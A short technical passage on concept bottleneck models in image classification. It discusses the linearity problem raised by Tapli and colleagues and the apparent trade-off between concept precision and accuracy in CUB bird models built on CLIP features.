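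Tapli and colleagues call the underlying cause the linearity problem. If the concepts are $h = Vz$ for features $z$ and the classifier computes $Wh$, the prediction is $(WV)z$, so the whole model is an ordinary linear classifier of the features. They insert a non-linear layer between the concepts and the classifier so that accuracy depends on whether the concepts are relevant. Accuracy is then a better test of the concepts, but the explanation is harder to read because the prediction is no longer a sum of one contribution per concept.

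A convincing case against the trade-off would need a model that classifies accurately using a short list of concepts, most of which are present in the image. Among the CUB models for which Panousis and Marcos list figures, none with a precision above 0.6 classified more than 62% of the birds correctly. That limit may also reflect weak design, since their label-trained models predicted attributes with a single linear layer on top of CLIP's image features. A better attribute predictor could raise both precision and accuracy.
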